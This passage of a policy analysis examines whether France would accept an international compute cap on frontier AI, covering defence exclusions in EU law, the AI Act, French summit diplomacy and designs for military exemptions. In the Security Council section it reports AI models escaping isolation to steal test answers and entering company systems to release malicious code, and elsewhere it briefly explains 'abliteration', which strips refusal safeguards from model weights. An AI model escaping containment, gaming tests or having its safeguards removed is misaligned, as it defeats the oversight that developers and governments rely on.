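| Cyber operations | Modest loss if the cap is above today's best models, serious if below | No new tools for defenders, though attackers who comply get none either | Severe loss |

These are judgements, and those about planning are the least certain because they depend on how quickly frontier models improve at long tasks. The effects of a moratorium would also depend heavily on its wording. If it banned only new models, the forces could carry on much as they do now. If it also stopped Mistral from maintaining models already sold, document analysis would suffer first, since it relies most on the company's products.

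If a cap bound only France, its forces could still import better models, because a limit on training does not forbid buying or downloading them. They could run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines or pay for access to American ones. France would then lose independence before it lost capability, which Lescure said it must avoid in defence. Imports would be least reliable for cyber operations, the field over which Washington cut off access in June.

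## Defence exclusions in French and European law

On 19 June 2026, while opening a new AMIAD building at Bruz, the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, designated defence AI an essential security interest. Under EU law, this status lets a member state depart from common rules to protect its security. She said the decision put AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography, according to the communiqué in the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). France guards its independence closely in those three fields, so the comparison could suggest that it would accept no outside limit on military AI.

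The decision is much narrower than the comparison, and its stated purpose is faster procurement. The ministry wants to be ready for a possible high-intensity conflict by 2030, and argues that ordinary purchasing rules rarely let it buy advanced technology quickly from suppliers it trusts. Vautrin expected the new status to bring in start-ups sooner and, where necessary, to cut delays from months to weeks. AMIAD is responsible for carrying out the decision.

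The Ministère des Armées defines defence AI as AI built into systems that allow the use or suppression of force. This clearly includes software that aims a gun, but does not seem to include a chatbot that drafts contracts. "Suppression", which the ministry does not explain, may cover jamming a drone or disabling an enemy radar. But Vautrin also called the decision crucial for cybersecurity, intelligence and the preparation of the forces, and much of that work involves no weapon, so officials may apply the definition more broadly than its wording suggests. Even then, it would cover military systems and not the general-purpose models that Mistral trains for all its customers.

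On 14 October, President Macron gave the subject more political weight by devoting an entire defence council, a closed meeting of senior ministers and military chiefs, to AI. *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* (Loupia, 2026) described this as ranking AI with nuclear weapons and space, which is a journalist's description rather than a legal status.

### Article 346

The communiqué refers only to "European law", but the basis is almost certainly Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which protects the "essential interests" of a state's security. France's public procurement code also cites Article 346 where it exempts some arms contracts from the usual procedures. The ministry may use other exceptions, since the EU's 2009 directive on defence procurement has its own provisions for urgent purchases in a crisis.

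One of Article 346's two provisions allows a state to take the measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in the production of or trade in "arms, munitions and war material". A ministry normally has to publish a notice, wait for companies to respond and compare their bids. Under this provision it can go straight to the company it wants, which could cut the time a purchase takes from months to weeks.

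The arms limb applies to products on a list that governments drew up in 1958. The list includes guided missiles and military electronics but not AI. The 2009 directive calls for a broad reading of the list as technology changes, so software built into a weapon should qualify. A general-purpose model qualifies less clearly. In a 2012 case about a turntable that the Finnish army had bought for electronic warfare tests, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a product with similar civilian uses counts only if its maker designed it, or substantially modified it, for military purposes. A targeting model would probably pass that test and an off-the-shelf Mistral assistant would not. The treaty also forbids measures under this limb that harm competition in products not intended for specifically military purposes.

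Under the other limb, no member state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. France could use this to withhold the number of chips in Asgard from the European Commission, and would not need Vautrin's decision to do so. The Ministère des Armées already chooses what to reveal about the machine, though it says it invited accredited journalists to a presentation of it on the afternoon of her speech.

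Neither limb gives states unlimited discretion. In 2009 the Court of Justice ruled against Finland and several other states that had refused to pay customs duties on imported military equipment, arguing in part that the paperwork would reveal secrets. A state that invokes Article 346 must show that the exception is necessary in the case at hand. Vautrin's designation may help the ministry make that argument, but it cannot exempt a whole category of contracts by itself.

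Governments depart from the common procurement rules most of the time. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, estimated in June 2026 that about 80% of defence purchases still went directly to a chosen supplier, according to IRIS (2026), a note from a French foreign policy institute. Between 2016 and 2018, governments advertised fewer than 12% of defence contracts in the EU's official database. IRIS adds that the member states, the Commission and industry have all applied the 2009 directive only partially while complaining that it does not work. The June decision therefore looks more like an extension of ordinary European purchasing practice to AI than a break with the rest of the world.

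Article 346 would be of limited use against an international cap on training compute, because it is an exception only to the EU treaties. If France ratified a treaty that required it to declare its large clusters, it could not cite Article 346 to the other parties to justify leaving one out. The article would matter if the EU wrote the cap into its own law and had the Commission check compliance. France could then withhold information about military sites from the Commission, but would still have to give it to the treaty's other parties unless the treaty itself made an exception.

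### The AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. Under the same article, the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security.

Because the exclusion depends on purpose, the Act can cover some uses of a piece of software and not others. Recital 24, part of the explanatory preamble, explains how this applies to dual-use systems. A company that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, but an army that uses the system for defence is exempt from the rules on use. If a police force or an aid agency later uses a military system, it must make sure that the system complies.

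The recital gives two reasons for excluding defence. National security is the sole responsibility of the member states under the EU treaties, and public international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Neither reason depends much on how capable a model is.

### What France sought in Brussels

The Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021, already excluded AI that was "exclusively" for military purposes, so France did not have to argue for the basic principle. The member states' joint position of December 2022 extended the exclusion to defence and national security and dropped the word "exclusively". The European Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's narrower wording.

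France was among the governments that pressed for the wider version. Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, reported in January 2025 that minutes of EU ambassadors' meetings showed the French representative insisting in November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence must stay. France had chaired the member states' negotiations in the first half of 2022. It is unclear how much of the final wording came from France, since many other governments wanted the same thing.

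France got most of what it wanted. The exclusion in the final text covers national security and defence as well as military purposes, and it protects contractors. But the final text also restored the word "exclusively", so a company with other customers cannot escape the Act by also selling to an army.

The French government fought harder, at least in public, over general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the large models that developers use to build other products. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first, and argued that the risks lie in how people use AI rather than in the technology itself. Rondepierre took much the same view when he told deputies in 2025 that any regulation would apply to uses.

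The three governments based their case on innovation and Europe's ability to compete, not on defence. In December 2023, after negotiators had agreed on binding rules, Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France withheld its support for some weeks, then joined the other member states in approving the text in February 2024. This is the closest precedent for a French decision on a frontier limit. France objected to protect its industry, won some concessions for open-weight models and accepted the result.

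The rules that France accepted include a compute threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it gives the model's developer extra duties. A developer that fulfils these duties can train a model of any size.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. It requires parties to make sure their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities still comply with international law. Matters of national defence fall outside the convention altogether, with no such condition.

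The convention's defence exclusion repeats, almost word for word, a sentence in the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 that places national defence outside the organisation's remit. It should therefore not be read as a French success. France was also not negotiating only for itself, since the Commission represented the EU in the talks on matters that EU law covers.

That division of labour could recur. The AI Act now regulates general-purpose models, so the Commission would probably claim a role in negotiating a cap on civilian training, while defence would stay with national governments. France might then get a military exclusion almost by default, because the Commission would have no mandate to include French military computers in the cap, and the other parties would have to ask the French government separately to include them.

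### A model for a bank and a navy

Suppose Mistral trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens and sells it to both a bank and the French navy. Training would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, just over the AI Act's threshold.

Mistral must notify the Commission, test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and then assess and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Like developers of smaller general-purpose models, it has to document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If it had used half as many tokens, the training run would have fallen below the threshold and the extra duties would not apply by default. An open licence would then free it from most of the documentation.

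These duties all follow from the civilian sale, and the navy's order removes none of them. The navy has no duties under the Act when it uses its copy to plan a mission, and AMIAD can fine-tune the copy on classified data without telling Brussels. Even a civilian company could do a fair amount of fine-tuning before taking on a model developer's duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the original training compute, here 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens, as in the earlier example, would take less than 1% of that.

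The table shows how the two legal categories would apply as the model spreads. The third column gives the most natural reading of the definition in Vautrin's decision.

| Use of the model | Do the AI Act's rules on use apply? | Is it "defence AI" under the June 2026 definition? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank answers customers' questions | Yes | No |
| The ministry drafts an arms contract | Probably not | Probably not |
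| The navy plans a mission | No | Arguable |
| Pendragon's robots turn orders into movements | No | Yes |
| Gendarmes search for a criminal suspect | Yes | No |

The AI Act treats law enforcement as a civilian purpose, even when soldiers carry it out. This explains the last row, since French gendarmes are soldiers by status but mostly do police work.

The navy still has legal duties outside the AI Act. French data protection law has separate rules for files that concern defence. International humanitarian law governs attacks whether or not software helped to plan them, and France, as a party to the relevant protocol, must review the legality of new weapons. Mistral may also need an export licence to sell a foreign army a version of its model adapted for weapons. None of these rules depends on how much compute was used to train the model.

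If Mistral built a command assistant on its civilian model and sold the assistant only to the navy, Article 2(3) would exclude the assistant, but the duties on the underlying model would remain.

If it trained a separate large model for the navy, it would be less clear whether the Act's military exclusion applied. That exclusion mentions only AI "systems", while the one for scientific research mentions both systems and models. A strict reader could conclude that a purely military model still has to meet the rules for general-purpose models. France would surely answer that national security is its own responsibility, and it would probably win. But the gap is relevant to a compute cap, which would regulate the training of models, where this exclusion is least precise.

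### What the pattern predicts

France prefers to keep its armed forces outside common rules in areas other than AI, too. In a case about a Slovenian soldier's guard duty, it told the Court of Justice that EU limits on working time should not apply to the military at all. The court disagreed in July 2021, exempting operations and some kinds of training but not every task a soldier performs. French politicians protested, and France's highest administrative court said it would not apply the limits if they prevented the state from freely using its armed forces.

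French constitutional law also complicates any treaty that involves foreign inspectors. In January 1999 the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews treaties before ratification, ruled that France could not join the International Criminal Court without amending its constitution. One reason was that the court's prosecutor could conduct some investigations on French soil without French officials present. A rule requiring foreign approval for training runs on a military computer would raise a similar question about sovereignty.

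But France did amend the constitution, and it ratified the court's statute in 2000. Serious worry about the armed forces led France to take a temporary exemption rather than refuse to join. It used a clause that let new members reject the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years, then gave up that protection early, in 2008.

These precedents make it likely that French negotiators would ask for a military exemption from a cap on frontier AI. They could cite the June decision and the many EU laws that exclude defence. Officials would probably include the request in their first draft before working out whether the cap would affect AMIAD.

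The precedents are a much poorer guide to what France would do if other states refused to exclude defence. Excluding it from the AI Act had little downside for anyone, because the Act mostly governs how people sell and use AI inside Europe, and a French military drone that does not follow its documentation rules does not make a German bank's chatbot less safe. But under a cap on AI capability, if one state's military could train models above the limit, that state's rivals would have less reason to stay below it, so the other parties would resist a defence exclusion.

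France has also never had to choose in these negotiations between an exclusion for defence and a rule it otherwise wanted, because the Commission offered the exclusion and the Council of Europe's statute guaranteed it. Arms control treaties are better precedents for that choice, since states do bargain over military capabilities when they negotiate them.

An exemption modelled on Article 2(3) would exempt Asgard but leave Mistral under the cap, because Mistral's large models are not exclusively military. Vautrin's definition would not cover them either, because a general-purpose model in training is not yet part of any system that allows the use of force. To protect the ministry's supply of new models, France would have to ask for a broader exemption than it obtained in the AI Act or than its minister claimed in June.

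## What France has signed on frontier AI

France's legal habits suggest it would ask for a military exemption from a limit on frontier AI. Its diplomacy is more direct evidence, because diplomats have discussed the models themselves. France has signed several international declarations on the risks of frontier AI since 2023, and it hosted the talks that produced the latest one. None of them is a treaty, so they have not obliged France to give anything up.

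### From Bletchley to Evian

In November 2023 France, the United States, China and 25 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, France and 26 other countries agreed to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. They intended to discuss proposals before the following summit, which France was due to host.

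Such thresholds could have become the basis for a limit. But the Paris summit of February 2025 concentrated on investment, wider access to AI and its environmental impact, and the final statement set no thresholds. France chaired the summit where the idea lapsed, but this is weak evidence that the French government disliked it, since the other governments did little to save it.

Macron took up regulation again at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, a few days after Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most advanced models. He urged the wealthy democracies to regulate such systems together, SecurityWeek reported. He said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger, but called their response "strictly nationalist". Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that he discussed releasing the most advanced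 models through "trusted partners" and planned to push for European access to them.

Macron accepted that a government might restrict a dangerous model, but objected to a restriction based on nationality. His alternative would control who can use a model but leave developers free to train it, unlike a compute cap. Two days after the Evian meeting, his armed forces minister declared defence AI an essential security interest.

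### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, around the UN General Assembly in New York, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal. The full text is in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories were worried by recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems.

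They want companies to do mandatory testing before releasing models and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

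The proposed institution is the part closest to a limit on frontier AI. Like the inspectors of a compute cap, its staff would need access to developers, and probably to their computers, to know that a model had crossed a threshold. But the signatories ask only to explore the idea, and crossing a threshold would only lead to a meeting of diplomats, during which the developer could keep training.

Capability thresholds would also be awkward for a defence ministry. An inspector can estimate training compute from the number of chips and the hours they run, but finding out what a model can do requires questioning it or setting it tasks. If the model was trained on intelligence reports, this testing could reveal far more than a count of chips.

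France was not among the first signatories of the call, although Germany, Spain and the Netherlands were. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 21 countries had signed by the next day. On 23 September, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* still described France as absent and reported that Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, had not reacted. It warned against treating a missing signature as opposition. Britain, Japan, the United States and China had not signed either.

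It is unclear whether or when France joined the Call for Control. The appeal remained open to other leaders, and a press report of 24 September counted France among the supporters, but the Finnish president's list does not confirm this. France may have held back because it was about to chair a Security Council meeting on the same subject and wanted to promote its own initiative. It probably had no serious objection to the appeal's contents, since by November it was willing to cite the Call for Control as groundwork for the Paris Call.

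### France at the Security Council

France used its presidency of the Security Council in September to call a meeting on AI for the 23rd. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) gives foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot's reasons for calling it. In July, OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated from the internet had broken into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude had also entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities.

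Barrot concluded that models can act outside the limits their designers intend and that they pose a real threat when they do. He thought it naive to assume governments know about every incident. In January 2025, before these incidents, Rondepierre had been far less worried about loss of control, so French diplomats evidently do not feel bound by AMIAD's view of the risk.

France invited four experts to open the session, according to FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, argued that companies choose to race and that the most advanced systems should need authorisation, which would be a real limit because an authority could refuse it. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company had already slowed some work and could do so again. Dario Amodei offered to let outside evaluators into Anthropic with access like a food inspector's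 and promised to slow development even if others did not, according to Lecourrier.vn's *IA : les patrons d’Anthropic et OpenAI appellent à la vigilance* (2026). The fourth was Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face. Mistral, the French company with the most to lose from a limit, was not among the four.

France supported an international framework and argued that the world could not leave AI to a few companies in a handful of countries. This argument could support or undermine the case for a cap, since it is a good reason for public control of OpenAI and Anthropic but also a reason to reject any rule that would freeze their lead over Mistral.

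In FrenchWeb's report, Greece was the country that raised the subject of military decisions. It insisted that humans be responsible for them and warned against introducing AI into the nuclear chain of command. France had more at stake than Greece because it has nuclear weapons and a military AI programme.

Barrot calls the meeting the first step in an international effort at regulation that will take time but is "irréversible". He would be unlikely to say this if his government opposed all international rules on AI, but regulation can mean anything from incident reports to a moratorium. The Security Council would also suit France as a place to negotiate, because it can pass resolutions that bind every UN member and France, as a permanent member, can veto any it dislikes. France would have no such veto under the 2025 draft treaty.

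### The Paris Call

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, some at the Élysée and many by video. The meeting produced a declaration, which the Élysée published that evening in *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) classes it as a diplomatic statement.

The signatories made three main commitments. They will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They accept responsibility according to their role, so developers must meet safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. They will also share information about serious incidents, including early warning signs, and protect whistleblowers.

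Each commitment leaves governments considerable discretion. They will publish only the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations, and France could classify anything about a military model as sensitive. Leaving standards to national authorities would also suit the defence ministry, whose technical authority on defence AI is already AMIAD's director. If the commitment applied to a model on Asgard, France could choose AMIAD, the agency that trained the model, to set its safety standards. The signatories also want independent evaluators, but do not require them to be foreign.

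Developers made the most concrete promise, which is to build mechanisms to shut down "model operations within their control", including during training and while their own staff use a model. This goes beyond a check before release because a model might cause harm before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's did in July. The mechanism could be as simple as a program that cuts the power to a training cluster or withdraws a model's permission to use other software, but it would have to work even if the model had access to the machines that run it.

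But the developers did not say when they would use these mechanisms. A company could keep its promise by installing an emergency switch that it never uses. Sixteen companies, including Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic, had made a stronger promise in Seoul in 2024. They agreed to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Paris Call refers to the Seoul commitments as groundwork but does not repeat the commitment not to develop or deploy such models.

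Mistral's promise covers only what is "within their control", so it would not apply to copies on the French armed forces' isolated networks, which Mistral cannot switch off. The ministry could shut the model down itself but has not promised to. Downloaded copies of any open-weight model leave much the same gap.

Developers also acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a way of removing a model's safeguards. An engineer compares the model's internal activity when it refuses a request with its activity when it complies, finds the pattern associated with refusal, and alters the parameters to suppress it. An army may have legitimate reasons to do something similar, since a model that declines to discuss explosives would be of little use to a bomb disposal unit. The developers did not promise a ban and stressed the benefits of open-weight models, a position that also suits Mistral and the ministry.

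The table compares the two texts on the points that matter most for a limit.

| Subject | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluators | Common framework, with developers supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Serious incidents | Governments share reports | Governments and companies share reports and warnings |
| International institution | Explore one that can enable verification | Explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help |
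| Stopping a model | States meet when a model crosses a threshold | Developers install shutdown mechanisms |
| Limit on training | None | None |
| Armed forces | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The text that France hosted is more detailed about what companies should do, and nine companies signed it, but it is weaker on testing and international institutions. It lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the commitments that follow do not specify what anyone would verify.

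Few governments have signed both. The official list for the Paris Call has nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Only five of them were among the 20 that launched the Call for Control. Germany, which signed in September, is missing from the November list. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. (Early press reports gave six countries and ten companies.)

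Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc. France can therefore gather a coalition for voluntary safety measures, but this coalition could not impose a cap on France's main rivals.

### Silence on armies and caps

The wording of the Paris Call does not exempt military models, and its signatories affirm the responsibility of "all actors in the AI ecosystem". A campaigner could fairly argue that France has already accepted common principles for all frontier models, including military ones, though it would be easy to read too much into the lack of an exemption.

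The signatories probably did not intend that. They write about safe adoption by citizens and businesses and about legal certainty for AI companies, and they do not mention the defence ministry's particular problems, such as classified training data. More importantly, nobody can enforce the declaration, so nobody needs an exemption from it. French diplomats determined to protect Asgard from inspection could sign it as readily as diplomats who did not mind inspections. The silence is therefore almost no evidence of which position France would take in negotiating a treaty.

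France has proposed banning autonomous weapons that humans cannot control and regulating the rest. This proposal concerns how armies use AI, not how anyone trains it, so it does not settle whether France would accept limits on frontier AI.

The absence of a capability limit is slightly better evidence. France hosted the meeting, and two of the best-known AI executives had called for slower development weeks before, so Macron had an opportunity to propose a cap in public. He may have judged that the others would not accept one, especially Mistral, which opposed a slowdown. Either way, a cap does not seem to have been a French priority in November, though France might still accept one that Washington and Beijing had agreed on.

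It is unclear whether any French minister has taken a public position on a pause or a compute cap. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reports that the French campaign group Pause IA called a march through Paris on 14 November to demand a treaty that would stop the AI race. The planned route led from the American embassy to the Chinese one, presumably because the organisers thought a treaty depends mainly on those two governments. A French minister could use the same argument to avoid taking a position.

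### The criticism from CeSIA

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, said the Paris Call lacked enforcement power. She also noted that the signatories had set no shared risk limits. CeSIA had helped organise a 2025 appeal for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, so it was judging the Paris Call by the standard of a binding agreement.

The criticism is right by that standard, because the declaration contains no penalties or deadlines and lets each developer decide whether a model has become too dangerous to keep running.

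The Paris Call adds little to the duties that the EU's AI Act already imposes on developers of the largest models, but it could help Japan, Canada and Britain develop compatible rules. A binding text would probably have had fewer signatures.

The Élysée has made no known reply to CeSIA, but Macron might answer along the lines of his message after the meeting. He said that all the participants had made commitments on independent public evaluation, sharing alerts and the responsibility of developers, and he described a future in which "l'engagement de chacun", everyone's commitment, would guarantee safety. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports the same priorities. CeSIA argues that commitments alone can't guarantee safety, because a company that falls behind its competitors will be tempted to break them.

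### The Tech Creators summit

Three weeks later, Macron was urging Europe to invest in AI faster. On 2 December, at a summit of "Tech Creators", the French presidency (Élysée) issued a second appeal named after Paris, the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), which focused on leadership and competitiveness. France and its partners launched the EFAI laboratory the same day. Macron had already called for a gigawatt of computing capacity in Europe.

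These plans are compatible with the Paris Call, since a country can build large models and test them carefully, but they would conflict with a low compute cap. A government that expected to sign such a cap soon would have been unwise to encourage investors to fund so much computing capacity, because much of it might then sit idle or serve only existing models.

Macron may consider a cap too unlikely to plan for. Or he may want France to have more computing power before negotiations begin, because countries with something to give up tend to have more influence over the terms. Either way, each new data centre would give France more to lose by accepting a low cap.

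### The 2027 election

Macron will probably not be the president who decides whether France accepts a global framework for AI safety. The constitution bars him from a third consecutive term, and France elects his successor in April 2027. In late November 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, whose term ends that December, pressed states to create such a framework within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026). Even if they met that deadline, the final decisions would come about six months after Macron left office.

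It is unclear where the candidates stand on a limit to frontier AI, but their parties' views on national independence give some indication. In the 2022 campaign, Marine Le Pen on the far right and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the radical left both wanted France to leave NATO's integrated military command, and together they won about 45% of the first-round vote. A president who found NATO's command too restrictive would be unlikely to welcome Chinese or American inspectors at Mont-Valérien.

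Computing independence also has support well beyond Macron's camp. Deputies from the far right and the communist-led group both criticised the choice of an American company to build Asgard. This support might make a future president more hostile to foreign supervision, but it could also make a cap on American developers more attractive. Neither group's criticism was about the risks of frontier models, so it is a poor basis for predicting a vote on a treaty.

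A new president could quickly change at least the tone of French diplomacy. The Security Council meeting and the Paris Call came from the Élysée and the foreign ministry, and neither legally obliges the next government to continue the work. The defence ministry's contracts and computers will remain in place whoever wins the election.

### The answer the record favours

France seems likely to accept the lighter limits, such as evaluations and incident reports, because it has endorsed them in principle and its main AI company has signed the same text. France might still seek an exemption if those duties became binding and applied to classified models.

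The declarations alone do not show whether France, if it accepted a compute cap or a moratorium, would insist on a military exemption. France has not supported wording that expressly covers state or military programmes, but it has not asked for an exemption either, since there has been no limit to be exempt from. Its conduct elsewhere makes an exemption more likely, above all in Brussels, where it insisted on excluding defence once the rules were going to be binding.

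The evidence least supports the view that France would refuse limits outright on defence grounds. A government firmly opposed to international control of AI would have had little reason to take the subject to the Security Council or to sign a declaration that calls verification urgent. Hosting the talks could also have been a way to keep the rules weak, and what happened to the Seoul thresholds in Paris fits that suspicion fairly well. Even so, the French texts and speeches point to investment and competition as the motive. If Macron's government did refuse a cap, the plans it presented on 2 December would explain the refusal better than anything its diplomats have said about the armed forces.

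## How a military exemption could be written and checked

If governments negotiate a compute cap, French diplomats will probably ask for a military exemption. The treaty could exempt defence entirely. It could ban large training runs everywhere but let armies run and fine-tune models freely, or it could allow each army a fixed amount of extra training at declared sites. It could also contain no exemption but let a state withdraw when its supreme interests are at stake.

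The table applies each design to Asgard, assuming the machine has 3,000 chips and the treaty uses the 2025 draft's thresholds. The allowance of 10²⁵ FLOP a year is invented for illustration.

| Design | What Asgard could train | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion of defence | Anything, up to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year | Nothing |
| Ban on large training runs everywhere | New models up to 10²⁴ FLOP, existing ones up to 10²³ | That no run passes the limit |
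| Military allowance | 10²⁵ FLOP a year, or 96 days of the machine's time | The number of chips and the total used |
| Right to withdraw only | The same as a civilian site, with foreign approval above 10²² FLOP | Whatever they check at a civilian site |

### Leaving defence out

With a full exclusion, France would keep all its military AI and would not even have to declare Asgard. The AI Act and the Council of Europe convention already exclude defence. France has a similar status under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises it as one of five nuclear-weapon states and does not require inspections of their weapons programmes.

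If the treaty exempted every model trained for the military, the other parties would lose most of what they wanted from it. For example, if Mistral were barred from training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, its engineers could get security clearance, move to Mont-Valérien and spend 96 days training a general-purpose model with ten times that much compute, officially for headquarters staff. The ministry could later declassify the model. Even if the treaty forbade declassification, Mistral could train a small civilian model to imitate the secret model's answers. That training run would stay under the cap, and inspectors would find nothing wrong with it.

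A full military exclusion would also put France at a disadvantage, because it would apply to every party, and the United States and China have far more computing power to move onto military sites. France would exempt a few thousand chips, while its rivals would exempt perhaps hundreds of thousands. Even on military grounds, France should arguably prefer a treaty that binds all three armies to one that binds none.

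### Banning only the large training runs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which France ratified in 1995, bans chemical weapons for every army but permits military work that does not involve using them, such as testing gas masks. A compute cap could follow the same pattern by banning large training runs for everyone while leaving armies free to use finished models.

France could still do nearly all the work that Asgard seems likely to do. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens would use 6% of the limit for existing models. France could not train a large model of its own, and Mistral could not train one for it. Other parties could not see what French forces do with their models, which might include research on better AI.

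The treaty would need to define fine-tuning by the amount of compute, because training a model on ten trillion tokens is ordinary training even if it is called fine-tuning. The limit would also have to apply to the total compute used to train each model. Otherwise AMIAD could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by putting one model through ten permitted runs.

Inference is a harder loophole to close. In a year, Asgard could use an existing model to write tens of trillions of tokens. AMIAD could keep the best few billion and fine-tune the model on them, which is roughly how developers already make their models better at mathematics and programming. Nearly all the computing would be inference, so it would not count towards the cap. The 2025 draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but it is less clear about text that a model writes months before anyone trains on it.

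### A military allowance

Nuclear inspectors already have a procedure for releasing material for military use. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty forbids them to make nuclear explosives but allows other military uses of nuclear material, such as fuelling submarine reactors. According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023), negotiators wrote paragraph 14 of the standard inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153, to cover those uses.

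A state that wants to use paragraph 14 tells the agency about the activity and promises not to make explosives with the material. The two sides agree on the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop. The agency must know the total quantity and composition of the material, but it does not approve the military activity or see classified information about it. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

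France would declare Asgard and promise to use it for no more than 10²⁵ FLOP of military training a year. No foreign official would read the training data or approve a run. France would probably find that kind of oversight the hardest part of the 2025 draft to accept. The other parties would have to tolerate some models above the cap without knowing what they can do.

The comparison with uranium fails when the material returns from military use, because a model can be copied. Inspectors can weigh the uranium that comes back from a submarine, but a model can stay on the military supercomputer Asgard while a copy goes to Mistral. Allies could also pool their allowances. Ten European armies with 10²⁵ FLOP each could together train a model at about today's frontier, so the treaty would have to cap the compute used for each model as well as each state's total.

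The Chemical Weapons Convention has an exemption that is easier to check. It lets each state keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection. The state may make them at a single small facility, whose main reaction vessels may hold no more than 500 litres in total. Inspectors can check that limit by measuring the vessels, without asking what the chemists are working on.

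The equivalent for AI would be a limit on chips. About 800 H100s running all year at 40% utilisation can perform 10²⁵ operations, so an army limited to 800 could hardly exceed the allowance, whatever it ran. Asgard is probably larger than that, so France would have to switch off much of the machine or let outsiders monitor how AMIAD uses it.

### A right to leave

Many arms control treaties let a state withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and the 2025 draft copies this wording. Asgard would get no special treatment while France remained a party. France would keep the final say over its own security, and the other parties would have to accept that it might leave. A state could abuse the right to withdraw by buying large numbers of chips for permitted inference, then leaving and using them for training.

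The other parties would therefore want plenty of warning before France withdrew. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long and the other parties would need time to react. Notice matters less for Asgard than for the civilian data centres that Macron wants, which could train a frontier model far sooner after France left.

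The 2025 draft requires a state to give a year's notice of withdrawal and to give up its large clusters before it leaves. Scher and colleagues define these clusters to include "every supercomputer", so France would have to give up EXA1-HE, which it uses to simulate its nuclear warheads. A government withdrawing because the country's survival was at stake would first have to hand over a machine that helps maintain its deterrent, so no French president is likely to regard withdrawal as a usable right.

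Even a milder withdrawal clause might leave it disputed whether a state has validly left. North Korea says it left the NPT, but Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. A treaty that expires after a fixed period unless the parties renew it would let France leave without claiming an emergency. But developers who expected it to lapse could spend its last year preparing to race.

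### The nuclear test ban

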